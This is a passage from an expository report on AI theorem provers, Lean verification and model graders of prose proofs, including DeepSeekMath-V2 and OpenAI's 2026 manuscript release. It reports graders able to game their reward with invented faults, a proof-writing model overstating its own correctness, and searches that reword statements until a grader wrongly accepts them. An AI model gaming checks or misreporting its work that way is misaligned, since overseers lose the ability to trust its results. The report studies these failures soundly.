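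The measured performance gives the objection some support. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested graders on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 caught 91%, and 24% of the errors it reported were real. Both were much better at detecting wrong definitions or missing conditions than changes in logic introduced by the translation. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

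A model judge approved all of Liu and colleagues' folklore lemmas as mathematically correct, but about a fifth of a sample of the unproved ones turned out to be unsound. Unproved statements are more likely than others to be false, so the judge's overall record was better than this. The judge also only had to decide whether each statement was true, which is easier than judging faithfulness.

However, a faithfulness grader has a much smaller task than a judge of whole proofs. It reads one short statement, and can read it before the search begins. The opening section showed how a nearly sound checker fails when a proposer submits a million guesses. A grader that reviews twelve fixed statements gives the proposer far fewer chances to find its blind spots. The statement also stays public, so anyone who doubts the verdict can reread it.

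Even an imperfect grader can improve a collection. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 translations are right. If a grader wrongly rejects 20 of those and accepts 5 of the 40 bad ones, 40 of the remaining 45 are faithful, or 89% instead of 60%. This helps with building training data or deciding what an expert should read first. It is not reliable enough for announcing that a model has settled a famous conjecture, because one announcement in nine would be about the wrong question.

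The danger returns if the grader becomes part of the search. A system that keeps rewording a statement until the grader accepts it and the prover succeeds will tend to find wordings that are easier to prove and that the grader wrongly accepts. It is safer to settle the statement first, have a person approve it if the answer matters, and only then start proving.

Developers could also ask a grader for evidence of a mismatch instead of a verdict. That evidence is *x* = 0 for the division example, the period of length zero for the vacuous problem, and the number 2 for the two sets. Lean can confirm how the formal statement treats each case, and a person who knows the original question can see at once that something is wrong. The grader then acts as another proposer, and its false alarms do little harm. Someone still has to read the statement when the grader finds no discrepancy, because that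 doesn't prove the statement is right.

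## Deciding what to try and when to stop

The checker can judge any candidate proof of a given formal statement, but it doesn't decide which candidates to produce, which statement to work on next, or how long to keep trying. Those decisions largely determine what a result costs. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a perfect score on the 2025 Putnam competition at $50 per problem, and note that many provers call a language model hundreds of times for each problem.

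The simplest policy is a limit set in advance. *ProofCoder* (2026), which concerns proofs about software, limits each attempt to 200,000 tokens of newly processed text and 5 million tokens in total, including text that the model reuses. It also stops after 30 minutes on any one lemma. The researchers chose these limits to control cost, and because early experiments found few extra proofs beyond them. The system doesn't estimate whether an attempt is likely to succeed, so it puts a lemma that it would have proved with more time on the same list as a false one.

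Other systems give some problems more effort than others, which usually requires a prediction of where effort will pay off.

### What AlphaProof's value estimate predicts

AlphaProof's value estimate predicts how many tactics remain in a proof. The network learns it mostly from proofs that AlphaProof found itself, so the estimate depends on which proofs this agent tends to find, as well as on the theorem. Suppose a state has a 4-tactic proof that AlphaProof always misses and a 30-tactic proof that it finds. The network learns to predict 30. If a later version finds the shorter proof, the target drops to 4.

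Because the training leaves out failed attempts, the estimate doesn't reflect the chance of failure. Suppose AlphaProof succeeds from one state in 1 search out of 100, with a proof of 3 tactics, and from another in 99 searches out of 100, with a proof of 10 tactics. The network learns to predict 3 and 10, which the search formula turns into scores of about 0.98 and 0.91, so the search looks first at the state where it nearly always fails. Estimates from states further along the path gradually replace the first one, so the search can recover, but it may have wasted a good deal of computation by then.

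*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) analyses a different kind of value, the probability of success within a fixed budget. Under an ideal policy, this value measures the share of theorems whose shortest verified proof fits within the budget. A low value means that a proof probably can't be found within that budget, and a larger budget would raise the value for the same theorem. Neither kind of value estimates whether a theorem is true.

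Developers can also train a value function on comparisons. The prover in *Compile to Compress* (2026) revises its proofs using Lean's output, and its value function learns to predict which of two intermediate versions has more potential. The first training pairs come from a random search. The trained function then guides the next search, which supplies pairs for the next round of training.

### The matchmaker

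The matchmaker, the program that hands out AlphaProof's training problems, uses no neural network to judge them. It keeps a record of recent attempts at each statement and applies the rules that Hubert and colleagues give in their Methods:

| Record of the statement | What the matchmaker does |
|---|---|
| Never tried, or tried only a few times | Gives it high priority |
| Tried often, solved on some recent attempts but not all | Gives it high priority |
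| Tried often, never solved recently | Lowers its priority |
| Proved many times in a row | Lowers its priority |
| Disproved | Never assigns it again |

The matchmaker also sets the number of simulations for each attempt. This number starts at a base value and grows by a fixed factor with each failure among the recent attempts, up to a cap. If the base were 1,000 simulations, the factor 2 and the cap 8,000, a statement with three or more recent failures would get 8,000 simulations.

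After repeated failures, AlphaProof attempts a statement less often but searches harder each time it does. This is a sensible hedge, because the reason for the failures can't be determined from the record. The statement might be true and hard, false in a way that is hard to demonstrate, or a bad translation that happens to be intractable. The matchmaker works without identifying the cause. A wrong guess wastes computation or postpones a proof that the network could have learned from.

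The priority given to mixed results is a rough estimate of what AlphaProof can only just do. This estimate is kept in a table of outcomes outside the network, and the network never receives it. During test-time learning, the same program stops assigning attempts at the target and its variants once AlphaProof has proved the target.

### Scores instead of predictions

No part of FunSearch predicts whether the search will succeed. The evaluator scores existing programs, and the population rules allocate effort based on those scores. When FunSearch builds a prompt, it picks a group of programs with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* is a temperature. If two groups differ by one point, the better one is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at *T* = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at *T* = 0.1. The temperature falls as an island fills with programs and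 then jumps back up, so the search alternates between exploring and exploiting.

The island rule works on a larger scale. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare each island to a separate small experiment. FunSearch clears the worst half of the islands every four hours, so promising experiments run for longer. The process has no natural end, and the user can take the best program so far at any time.

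This works only if the score rises gradually as programs improve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they were unsure how to score a failed proof. AlphaProof's value estimate provides such a score, but it is a prediction, whereas FunSearch's score is a measurement. A measured score still doesn't show whether further edits will improve a program. A program that builds a cap set of 496 vectors scores 496 whether it is one edit away from 512 or at a dead end.

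### Predicting the next attempt

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues built a separate program to decide when a prover should give up. Their system splits a theorem into lemmas and asks an 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 for proofs. After two failures on the same target, a small statistical model called a logistic regression estimates *q*, the chance that the next attempt will succeed. It has only three inputs: how similar the failed proofs are to each other, how varied Lean's error messages are, and how many attempts there have been. The average length of the earlier attempts gives the expected cost *c*. The system tries again if

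*q* − *λc* > 0

and otherwise drops the whole set of lemmas and starts a new one. The constant *λ* sets the price of computation. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, the settings that the team tested require a success chance of at least 0.02% at the most generous and 4% at the strictest.

The team trained the regression on 42 PutnamBench problems and tested it on another 43. It used 28.9% less computation on average than a fixed number of attempts per target, for the same share of problems solved. At one setting, the fixed policy solved 44.0% of the problems, and the adaptive one solved 43.6% with 28% less computation. A policy that counted attempts but ignored the failures would have saved 13.1%.

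When the researchers also gave the regression the prover's true success probability on each target, the saving rose to 62.0%. Adding random errors of about five percentage points to that probability cut the saving to 28.2%. Many of the true probabilities are presumably small, so an error of five points can make a hopeless target look promising. Accurate estimates of the prover's chances would therefore save a lot of money, but they are hard to obtain. The saving might also differ on other problems. The team used only problems that a larger version of the same prover had reportedly solved, so the regression never had to recognise an impossible task, apart from faulty lemmas that the system itself produced.

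*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) first samples five proofs of each theorem. If Lean rejects them all, a language model called the "Critic" reads the statement and some of the failed attempts with Lean's verdicts, and estimates the chance that a longer search will succeed. A theorem with a low estimate gets a small search budget. The Critic is the same model that writes the proofs, given a different prompt, so its estimate is closer to a model judging its own ability than a separate regression's would be.

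The estimates were informative on the miniF2F test problems that reached the Critic:

| Model | Solved when the Critic's estimate was below 0.1 | Solved otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 23 | 25 of 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1 of 29 | 35 of 49 |

The table overstates the Critic's accuracy, because a low estimate also reduced the search that could have proved the estimate wrong. When the researchers turned this triage off, Claude solved one more theorem and GPT-6 Luna solved five more. One extra theorem is within the variation between runs, but five probably is not. Triage cut the cost of the search by 21% to 29%. The Critic also labelled one theorem false as stated, but the system later proved it, so counting the Critic's verdict as a disproof would have led the system to report a falsehood.

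Other predictions are less reliable. *FVSpec* (2026), a benchmark of statements about real software, used a small Claude model to predict whether an agent could finish each proof. Three stronger models then tried 100 problems labelled "easy" and 100 labelled "hard". On average, they solved 70% of the "easy" problems and 49% of the "hard" ones. Skipping every "hard" problem in this sample would therefore lose about two-fifths of the proofs.

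*Planning to Hammer* (2026) works with Rocq and estimates which lemmas an existing automatic prover can prove. A linear formula with 28 features, such as goal size, scores the difficulty of each lemma in a proposed breakdown, and the system prefers the breakdown whose hardest lemma has the lowest score. In one example, it chose a breakdown with a maximum score of 0.51 over one with 0.89. The formula can underestimate the difficulty of a lemma whose short goal refers to a complicated definition.

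Estimates that guide a search are sometimes made inaccurate on purpose. In *LEVER* (2026), a language model places each open goal in one of seven bands for the cost or length of its proof. The system then multiplies the length estimate by 0.2, making it too low, so that the search will explore shorter proofs. These model calls take up 0.89% of the system's spending. The researchers also found that a defensible estimate can be harmful. When the aim was a proof that cites few results from outside its subject, they first estimated zero for every goal, since zero is always possible. Every untried goal then looked better than the work already done, and the search kept starting again, so they replaced zero with a constant of 4.

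### What a failed search shows

Suppose a theorem has a proof and each attempt finds one with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The chance that 2,000 attempts all fail is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. If no proof exists, all 2,000 attempts are certain to fail. In both cases the kernel correctly rejects 2,000 files, so an observer can't tell for certain from the rejections alone whether a proof exists.

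Failed attempts are some evidence that no proof exists, but how much depends on the prover. Suppose someone starts with even odds between "no proof exists" and "a proof exists, and this prover finds it with probability 0.001 per attempt". After 2,000 failures, the chance that a proof exists drops to 12%. If the prover's success rate were 0.0001 instead, the chance would drop only to 45%. Interpreting the failures therefore requires knowing how good the prover is at problems of this kind, which nobody needs to know to trust an accepted proof.

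FunSearch's success rate varied widely between problems. On one admissible set problem, 60% of its runs found a set of the largest possible size, so three runs would all fail only about 6% of the time. Only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set of 512 vectors, so there three runs would all fail 92% of the time.

Provers also keep solving more problems as the number of attempts grows into the thousands. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports results for a system that writes a new proof on every attempt without using its earlier failures. On PutnamBench it solved 48 problems with 32 attempts each, 59 with 64, and 93 with 2,048. Stopping at 32 attempts would have missed nearly half of the 93. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 57 with 32 attempts when it could correct its own errors. So 32 failed attempts at the same theorem can mean different things for different provers.

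### Trying to prove the opposite

A search can reveal more if it also looks for a disproof, as AlphaProof does throughout its training. A disproof is a proof of the negation, so the kernel can check it. If the logic is consistent, finding a disproof shows that no proof exists, whereas a failed search for a proof leaves that open.

Trying to prove and disprove a statement at the same time uses some of the attempts in the wrong direction. Suppose a search makes 4,000 attempts, and each one aimed in the right direction succeeds independently with probability 0.001. If they all try to prove the statement, the search succeeds 98% of the time when the statement is true and never when it is false. With 2,000 attempts in each direction, it settles the question 86.5% of the time, whether the statement is true or false. The even split is clearly better for automatic translations, which are often false,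 but it would waste half the attempts on a textbook theorem.

Searching for both a proof and a disproof doesn't help when the disproof is as hard as the original problem, as it was for many of the wrong answers to the sixth problem of the 2024 Olympiad. In such cases, a failed search for contradictions in a formal statement is easy to misread, because it doesn't show that none exist.

Some statements can't be proved or refuted from the axioms. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that every infinite set of real numbers is either the same size as the whole numbers or the same size as all the real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory can't settle it if they are consistent, and Lean's three standard axioms leave it open too. A prover that tried both to prove and to refute it would run forever or until its budget ran out, and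 its log would look like the log for a hard theorem. Mathematicians know the hypothesis can't be settled this way because they proved a separate theorem about the axioms. A prover could in principle find and check such a theorem, but only if someone asked it to work on that question instead.

### Why a better proposer does not fix the "no"

In their November 2026 preprint *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim formalize this asymmetry as a proposition about two forms of statement.

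The first form, which logicians call Σ₁, is "some witness exists". For example, a number is *perfect* if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. A single example would settle the question, because anyone could add up its divisors. The opposite form, Π₁, is "no witness exists". Checking any finite list of odd numbers does not show that no odd number is perfect, so only a general proof could establish it.

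"This theorem has a proof" is a statement of the first form, whose witness is a file that the kernel accepts, and "this theorem has no proof" is a statement of the second form. Logicians have known since the 1930s that provability is *undecidable* in any consistent system with enough arithmetic and a mechanical test for its axioms. No program can correctly sort every statement in such a system into provable and unprovable.

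Kang and Kim then consider a loop with any proposer and any stopping rule, provided that both are programs that always finish. The loop tests candidates one by one, answers "yes" if one passes, and answers "no" if it reaches its limit. The limit may be different for each problem. They prove four things:

- The loop always gives an answer.
- Each "yes" is correct, and the candidate that passed is the evidence for it.
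- If the collection of problems that have an answer is undecidable, the loop wrongly says "no" to infinitely many of them.
- Without a limit, a loop that eventually tries every possible candidate will find every answer that exists, but it will run forever on the problems that have none.

The proof of the third point is short. Suppose the loop gave a wrong "no" on only finitely many problems. Someone could list those problems in a table and add an instruction to answer "yes" to any problem in it. The corrected program would then be right about every problem, which is impossible for an undecidable collection. The proof assumes only that the proposer is a program that always finishes, so it covers a model trained on every proof ever written, the adaptive stopping rules above, and a prover that keeps training while it works on one problem, if the prover's random choices are fixed in advance.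 Kang and Kim call this result *proposer independence*.

The mathematics is old, as the paper acknowledges, and the proposition is easy to overrate. It shows that there are infinitely many wrong answers, but not how often a real prover is wrong, and the wrong answers might be rare among the theorems that people care about. A better proposer still finds more proofs within the same budget. The result also doesn't apply to a collection of problems that some program can decide. Whether dimension 8 contains a cap set of 513 vectors is a finite question, so a "no" from a complete search would be reliable. But with roughly 10⁷⁸⁰ sets to examine, nobody can run that search, and in practice a "no" is as weak as before. A "yes" is only as reliable as the check, and Lean's kernel has had bugs.

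The proposition implies that every consistent system of this kind must leave some statements open, as the usual axioms of set theory do with the continuum hypothesis. If the axioms proved or refuted every statement, a program could sort all statements correctly by alternating between searching for a proof and searching for a disproof, because one of the searches would always succeed. No program can sort all statements correctly, so some have neither a proof nor a disproof, and for those the search for a disproof never succeeds.

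Kang and Kim argue that missing a proof that exists does little harm in mathematics, because nobody treats an unsuccessful search as evidence that a theorem is unprovable. Missing a witness does much more harm when people conclude that none exists, as they do when they call software safe because a search found no bugs.

### Estimates and acceptance

Most of these systems use some estimate of what a solver can do, but the estimates sit in different places:

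| System | Estimate about the solver | Where it sits | What it steers | Can it affect acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, search | Tactics left in a proof this agent would find | Proof network | Which states to explore | No |
| AlphaProof, matchmaker | Recent successes and failures on a statement | Separate program | Which statements to try, and for how long | No |
| AlphaProof, translator | Agreement among its own translations | Vote over the model's outputs | Which formal statement to use | Yes, by changing the question |
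| AlphaGeometry | Probability of each suggested point | Language model | Which points to try | No |
| FunSearch | None | – | Evaluator's scores do the steering | The same scores decide acceptance |
| Rögnvaldsson and colleagues | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Separate regression | Retry or start again | No |
| Acharya and colleagues | Chance that a longer search succeeds | Same model, different prompt | Budget for each theorem | No |
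| *LEVER* | Cost and length of a proof | Language model | Which goals and breakdowns to pursue | No |
| *Planning to Hammer* | Difficulty for the automatic prover | Linear formula | Which breakdown to try first | No |
| *ProofCoder* | None | – | Fixed limits end the search | No |

"No" in the last column means that a bad estimate can't get a false proof accepted. A bad estimate can still determine which true theorems the system proves, since the checker can't accept a candidate that the system never generates. The translator is the exception because its vote selects the statement that the kernel will check. FunSearch differs because it uses the same evaluator to steer the search and to judge success, so a flaw in the evaluator damages both.

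Solvers in these pipelines don't need self-knowledge to have their work accepted, but that doesn't show they lack it. If two provers submitted the same files to Lean, the same theorems would be accepted even if one prover could have predicted every failure and the other none. A general language model that writes Lean proofs may know a good deal about its own limits, and an accepted proof is no evidence either way.

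The Critic's figures are some evidence that such a model can predict its own results, but it may only be judging how hard each theorem is. The same theorems are hard for many provers, so a good judge of difficulty would predict any prover's results well. A better test would have the model predict both its own results and those of a different prover of similar strength, using the same information for each. If it were consistently more accurate about itself, that would suggest it can assess its own abilities.

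## Proofs in ordinary language, graded by models

Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in ordinary language, and no conventional program can check such a proof. Since 2025, several systems have solved hard problems with ordinary-language proofs and no formal checker. One model writes a proof, and a *grader*, which may be the same model, checks it for errors. A grader can pass a bad proof or reject a good one.

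### A loop without a kernel

The grader receives the problem and the proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. The writer then revises the proof using that list. The two steps repeat until the grader finds nothing wrong or the budget runs out.

Grading a prose proof takes more discretion than checking a proof term. Suppose a proof contains the step "*n*² is even, so *n* is even". This is true, and most mathematicians would accept it without a reason, though an examiner might want one. Lean accepts only a version that supplies the reason. The step "*n*² is a multiple of 12, so *n* is a multiple of 12" looks similar, but it fails for *n* = 6. The grader has to decide which steps need a reason and notice which are false.

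Prose proofs don't need a formal statement, so the method also works where Mathlib lacks the definitions. A system that works in prose could have started immediately on the 2024 Olympiad problem that experts were slow to state in Lean.

Research mostly found that models from 2023 and 2024 were poor at correcting their own reasoning. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, by the Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026), cites a 2024 finding that helps explain why. Models that could not locate an error in a chain of reasoning could often fix it once someone told them where it was.

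Training did little to make models better at checking proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewarded a correct final answer, which a model can reach by bad reasoning. Models trained this way often declared proofs valid despite obvious flaws.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained both to write proofs and to grade them. DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof scores 0. The grader learned to write an analysis followed by a score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and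 the expert's, so it received 0.5 if it gave a fatally flawed proof a score of 0.5.

This reward ignores the grader's reasons. A grader could give a bad proof the 0 it deserved, justify the score with a fault that does not exist, and still receive the full reward. The team therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, a model that reads the grader's analysis and judges whether the faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the grader's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the grader's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Part of that gain may only reflect the grader learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

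The team then used the grader to train the model that writes the proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, this model tended to call its work correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The team changed the reward so that 76% of it depended on the proof's score and 24% on the self-assessment. The self-assessment earns reward only to the extent that its score matches the grader's and the faults it names are real.

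| Grader's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reward is higher for admitting failure than for claiming a false success, and highest for finding and fixing the fault before answering. This trains the model to judge whether its own output is right, which AlphaProof never needed to do.

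As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, models supplied all the labels. The grader analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a fault. A proof took the lowest score it had received if the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses that gave that score. If it upheld no reported fault, the proof counted as correct. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. When Shao and colleagues checked the automatic labels, they found that these agreed well with expert judgement. Still, if every analysis misses an error, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next grader learns from it.

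### Sixty-four readings per proof

For hard problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 scored analyses of each. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a revision for each pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds and stops early if a proof passes all 64 analyses. A single model writes and analyses all the proofs, so the system chooses which proof to submit based on the model's judgement of its own work.

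Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and earned gold-level marks on the 2024 Chinese olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 readings, and on the others the model usually found the real faults in its own work. All three contests took place before DeepSeek released the model, so it is harder than it was for AlphaProof in 2024 to rule out that the training data included solutions.

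Sixty-four readings by one model also give less protection than 64 independent readings would. If each reading independently had a 90% chance of missing an error, all 64 would miss it about once in 850 cases. But an error that fits the model's misconceptions can get past every reading. Liu describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, in number theory, that passed twelve rounds of checking by three different frontier models before a differently organised checker found an error. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), which presents a proof developed with AI agents, treats agreement among such agents as evidence for further checking, not as a proof.

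An experimental OpenAI model reached gold level in prose before DeepSeek did, scoring 35 out of 42 at the July 2025 IMO under the contest's time limits. According to a post on the Lean users' forum, it worked without Lean or other tools. Liu notes that former IMO medallists marked its proofs, whereas Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned the same score with official certification. Shao and colleagues credit ByteDance's Seed-Prover with Lean proofs of five of the six problems, as many as the prose systems solved.

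### How often model graders are wrong

A grader can pass bad proofs or reject good ones, and the two error rates have to be measured together because a grader that rejects everything never passes a bad proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which Liu co-wrote, measures both rates for a checker called OSVerify. One agent splits a proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and a second agent decides whether each proposed error is real and serious. The design relies on the observation that one specific objection is easier to judge than a whole proof.

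The table gives the share of invalid proofs that each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. The three test sets contain solutions to Putnam problems, difficult recent problems, and research problems from a 2026 challenge called First Proof. The graders ran on gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that the researchers chose to imitate cases where a problem is too hard for the grader to handle reliably.

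| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 readings | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that the single grader could stay within the 5% limit only by passing every proof. The percentages are also rough, because the First Proof set has only 35 valid proofs, so a 5% limit allows just one wrongful rejection. Stronger graders would presumably do better on these problems, but mathematicians will also want to use them on harder ones.

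Even the grader with the best result on the First Proof set accepts many wrong proofs. If half of the submitted proofs are right, about 72% of the accepted ones will be right. If only one in ten is right, that share falls to about 22%. These figures are for a single round of grading. A search that rewrites proofs until the grader accepts them would do worse, because each rewrite gives the grader another chance to accept a wrong proof.

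Graders do well when they have a good proof for comparison. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared a model's proofs with those in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid. The judge reported 29 errors, and two of the study's own researchers confirmed 26. The three false alarms came from propositions about square numbers, where the judge marked the model down for omitting cubes, which Heath's proof treats but the proposition never mentions. This kind of comparison can't help with an open problem, which has no earlier proof.

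### From contests to open problems

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their own current research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Experts eventually judged about five of the company's ten attempts correct. The attempts they rejected included one that had at first seemed likely to be right. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in prose, solved six of the lemmas according to a majority of assessors. In a separate study of 700 open Erdős problems, it solved four on its own.

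Longer projects build results on one another, so a wrongly accepted proof can introduce errors into later ones. Liu and his collaborators built Danus, a group of agents that stores each result in a shared graph once a grader has accepted its proof. Other agents may then use the result without rereading the proof. In one five-day run on a problem about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence), the graph grew to 3,157 results, and the final proof used 499 of them. If each of those 499 independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 61%. Liu lists occasional wrong acceptances among Danus's limitations.

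A proof written in prose can also misquote its sources. Liu's group built another agent, Rethlas, whose instructions require it to quote every outside theorem in full. One proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. To avoid copying the text, the agent cited a survey instead, but the survey's version of the theorem lacks the part the proof needed. This mistake would have caused an error in Lean, where a proof can use only what a cited lemma formally states.

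### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The largest test of prose proofs so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a problem in operator algebras from the 1940s. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

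Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the repository lists about 42% of the main results as formalized in Lean. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some of the unformalized results may contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification.

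A Lean file in the repository does not settle a result's status either. Kang and Kim looked at the claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. The catalogue of formalizations includes Lean code for this claim but lists the review status as "unchecked". The release notes list the result as one of two exceptions to the fixed procedure that produced the rest.

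A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two took from it. By 9 October, the release notes gave the total as 719. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. The company credits its internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. A sign error of this kind would stop a Lean proof from compiling.

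Mathematicians' reactions depended partly on what they could check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that lack Lean verification, and wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, found seven of them relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof. Even reading the abstracts is a burden, since OpenAI's guide to the release is about 40 pages long.

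### What auditors found

Liu reports that OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, including the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify is his own group's tool, but the experts' confirmation makes the finding fairly solid. It suggests that pipelines that write proofs in ordinary language may often produce flawed arguments for true theorems.

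*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reached a more favourable result for the August release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It reviewed 18 assessments of the prose and found no confirmed substantive error in any of the main results. The assessments vary in depth, and one reviewer wanted a major revision of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture because its analysis was too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki also organised the project and wrote some of its reviews, so they are not independent judges of it.

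The auditors first reported a reversed condition in the chapter on quantum parallel repetition, which concerns playing many copies of a game at once. A lemma there requires the average probability of failure on the remaining copies to exceed a threshold. The manuscript writes failure as the symbol for success with a bar over it, and the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar. The auditors therefore objected to a condition about success that the manuscript does not contain. Their objection was plausible for the altered formula, but they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Accounts that still list this as an error in OpenAI's proof are out of date.

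Proofs by people have similar defects. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to help examine the computer calculations behind a proof in a peer-reviewed physics journal, and found 11 defects that affect the proof. The theorem may still be true, but the published calculations do not establish it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the field's leading journals. Models audited the formal statements, and the researchers checked the models' findings. Seven of the papers left out assumptions, most of them trivial, without which the theorem as printed is false. Another 11 of the 50 formal statements contained the researchers' own mistakes.

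### Prose, Lean or both

The two routes leave different things for a reader to check.

| | Prose proof with model graders | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anything a mathematician can write down | Topics whose definitions and background results exist in Lean, or that someone is willing to formalize |
| Extra cost of checking | Repeated readings by models, then by experts | Writing the formal proof, after which rechecking is cheap |
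| Errors likely to get through | Missing steps, wrong signs, misquoted theorems | A statement that means something else, and occasionally a kernel bug |
| What the reader trusts | The graders, their training data and any expert reviewers | The trusted base and the wording of the statement |

The effort of formalizing proofs in Lean has become less of an objection. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it. The second stage took about a sixth of the total time, though these hours do not measure the computing power used. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes less time, one to five hours per paper, but it produces a list of suspected errors, not a guarantee of correctness.

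A sensible way to combine the two methods is to have a model search for a proof in prose, where it can draw on all of mathematics. Graders can then filter out many of the bad proofs with little effort before anyone formalizes the rest. The rejected proofs should probably go back for revision, because a grader may be wrong, and even a real error may be repairable.

Formalization can also improve a proof written in ordinary language. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to formalize part of a famous result in quantum computing. The agents recorded each gap they found in the written proof, with a proposed correction and its effect on later results. One correction, now included in the main theorem, requires a sampling parameter to be greater than zero.

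Some companies already publish both forms. Axiom, which makes Axiom Prover, aims for journal papers that pair a readable proof with a Lean formalization, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). For a release as large as OpenAI's in October, Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested the simpler rule of announcing the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

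## Software, physical systems and agents that act

Lean proofs suit a generator and checker pipeline unusually well. Someone writes the exact statement before the search starts. Lean's kernel checks each candidate with little computation and, apart from rare bugs, accepts only valid proofs. A wrong candidate wastes computing time but does no other damage. A theorem about prime numbers concerns only prime numbers, so nobody has to check whether a real machine behaves as the proof assumes.

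Using the method elsewhere requires the same four things: a specification written in advance, a fast and sound check, candidates that do no harm before they are checked, and a model that matches the world.

| Kind of work | Specification in advance | Cheap and sound check | Harmless until checked | Model matches the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Yes, though it may leave things out | Yes | Yes | Only if the hardware and the unproved code behave as assumed |
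| Code accepted on tests | Only examples | Cheap but not sound | Only in a sandbox, because a test runs the code | Only if the tests resemble real use |
| Claims about data | Yes, after translation | Yes, for the inference | Usually, because looking up data changes nothing | Only if the data are right and people read them correctly |
| Open-ended agent tasks | Rarely | Rarely | No | Rarely |

### What tests cover

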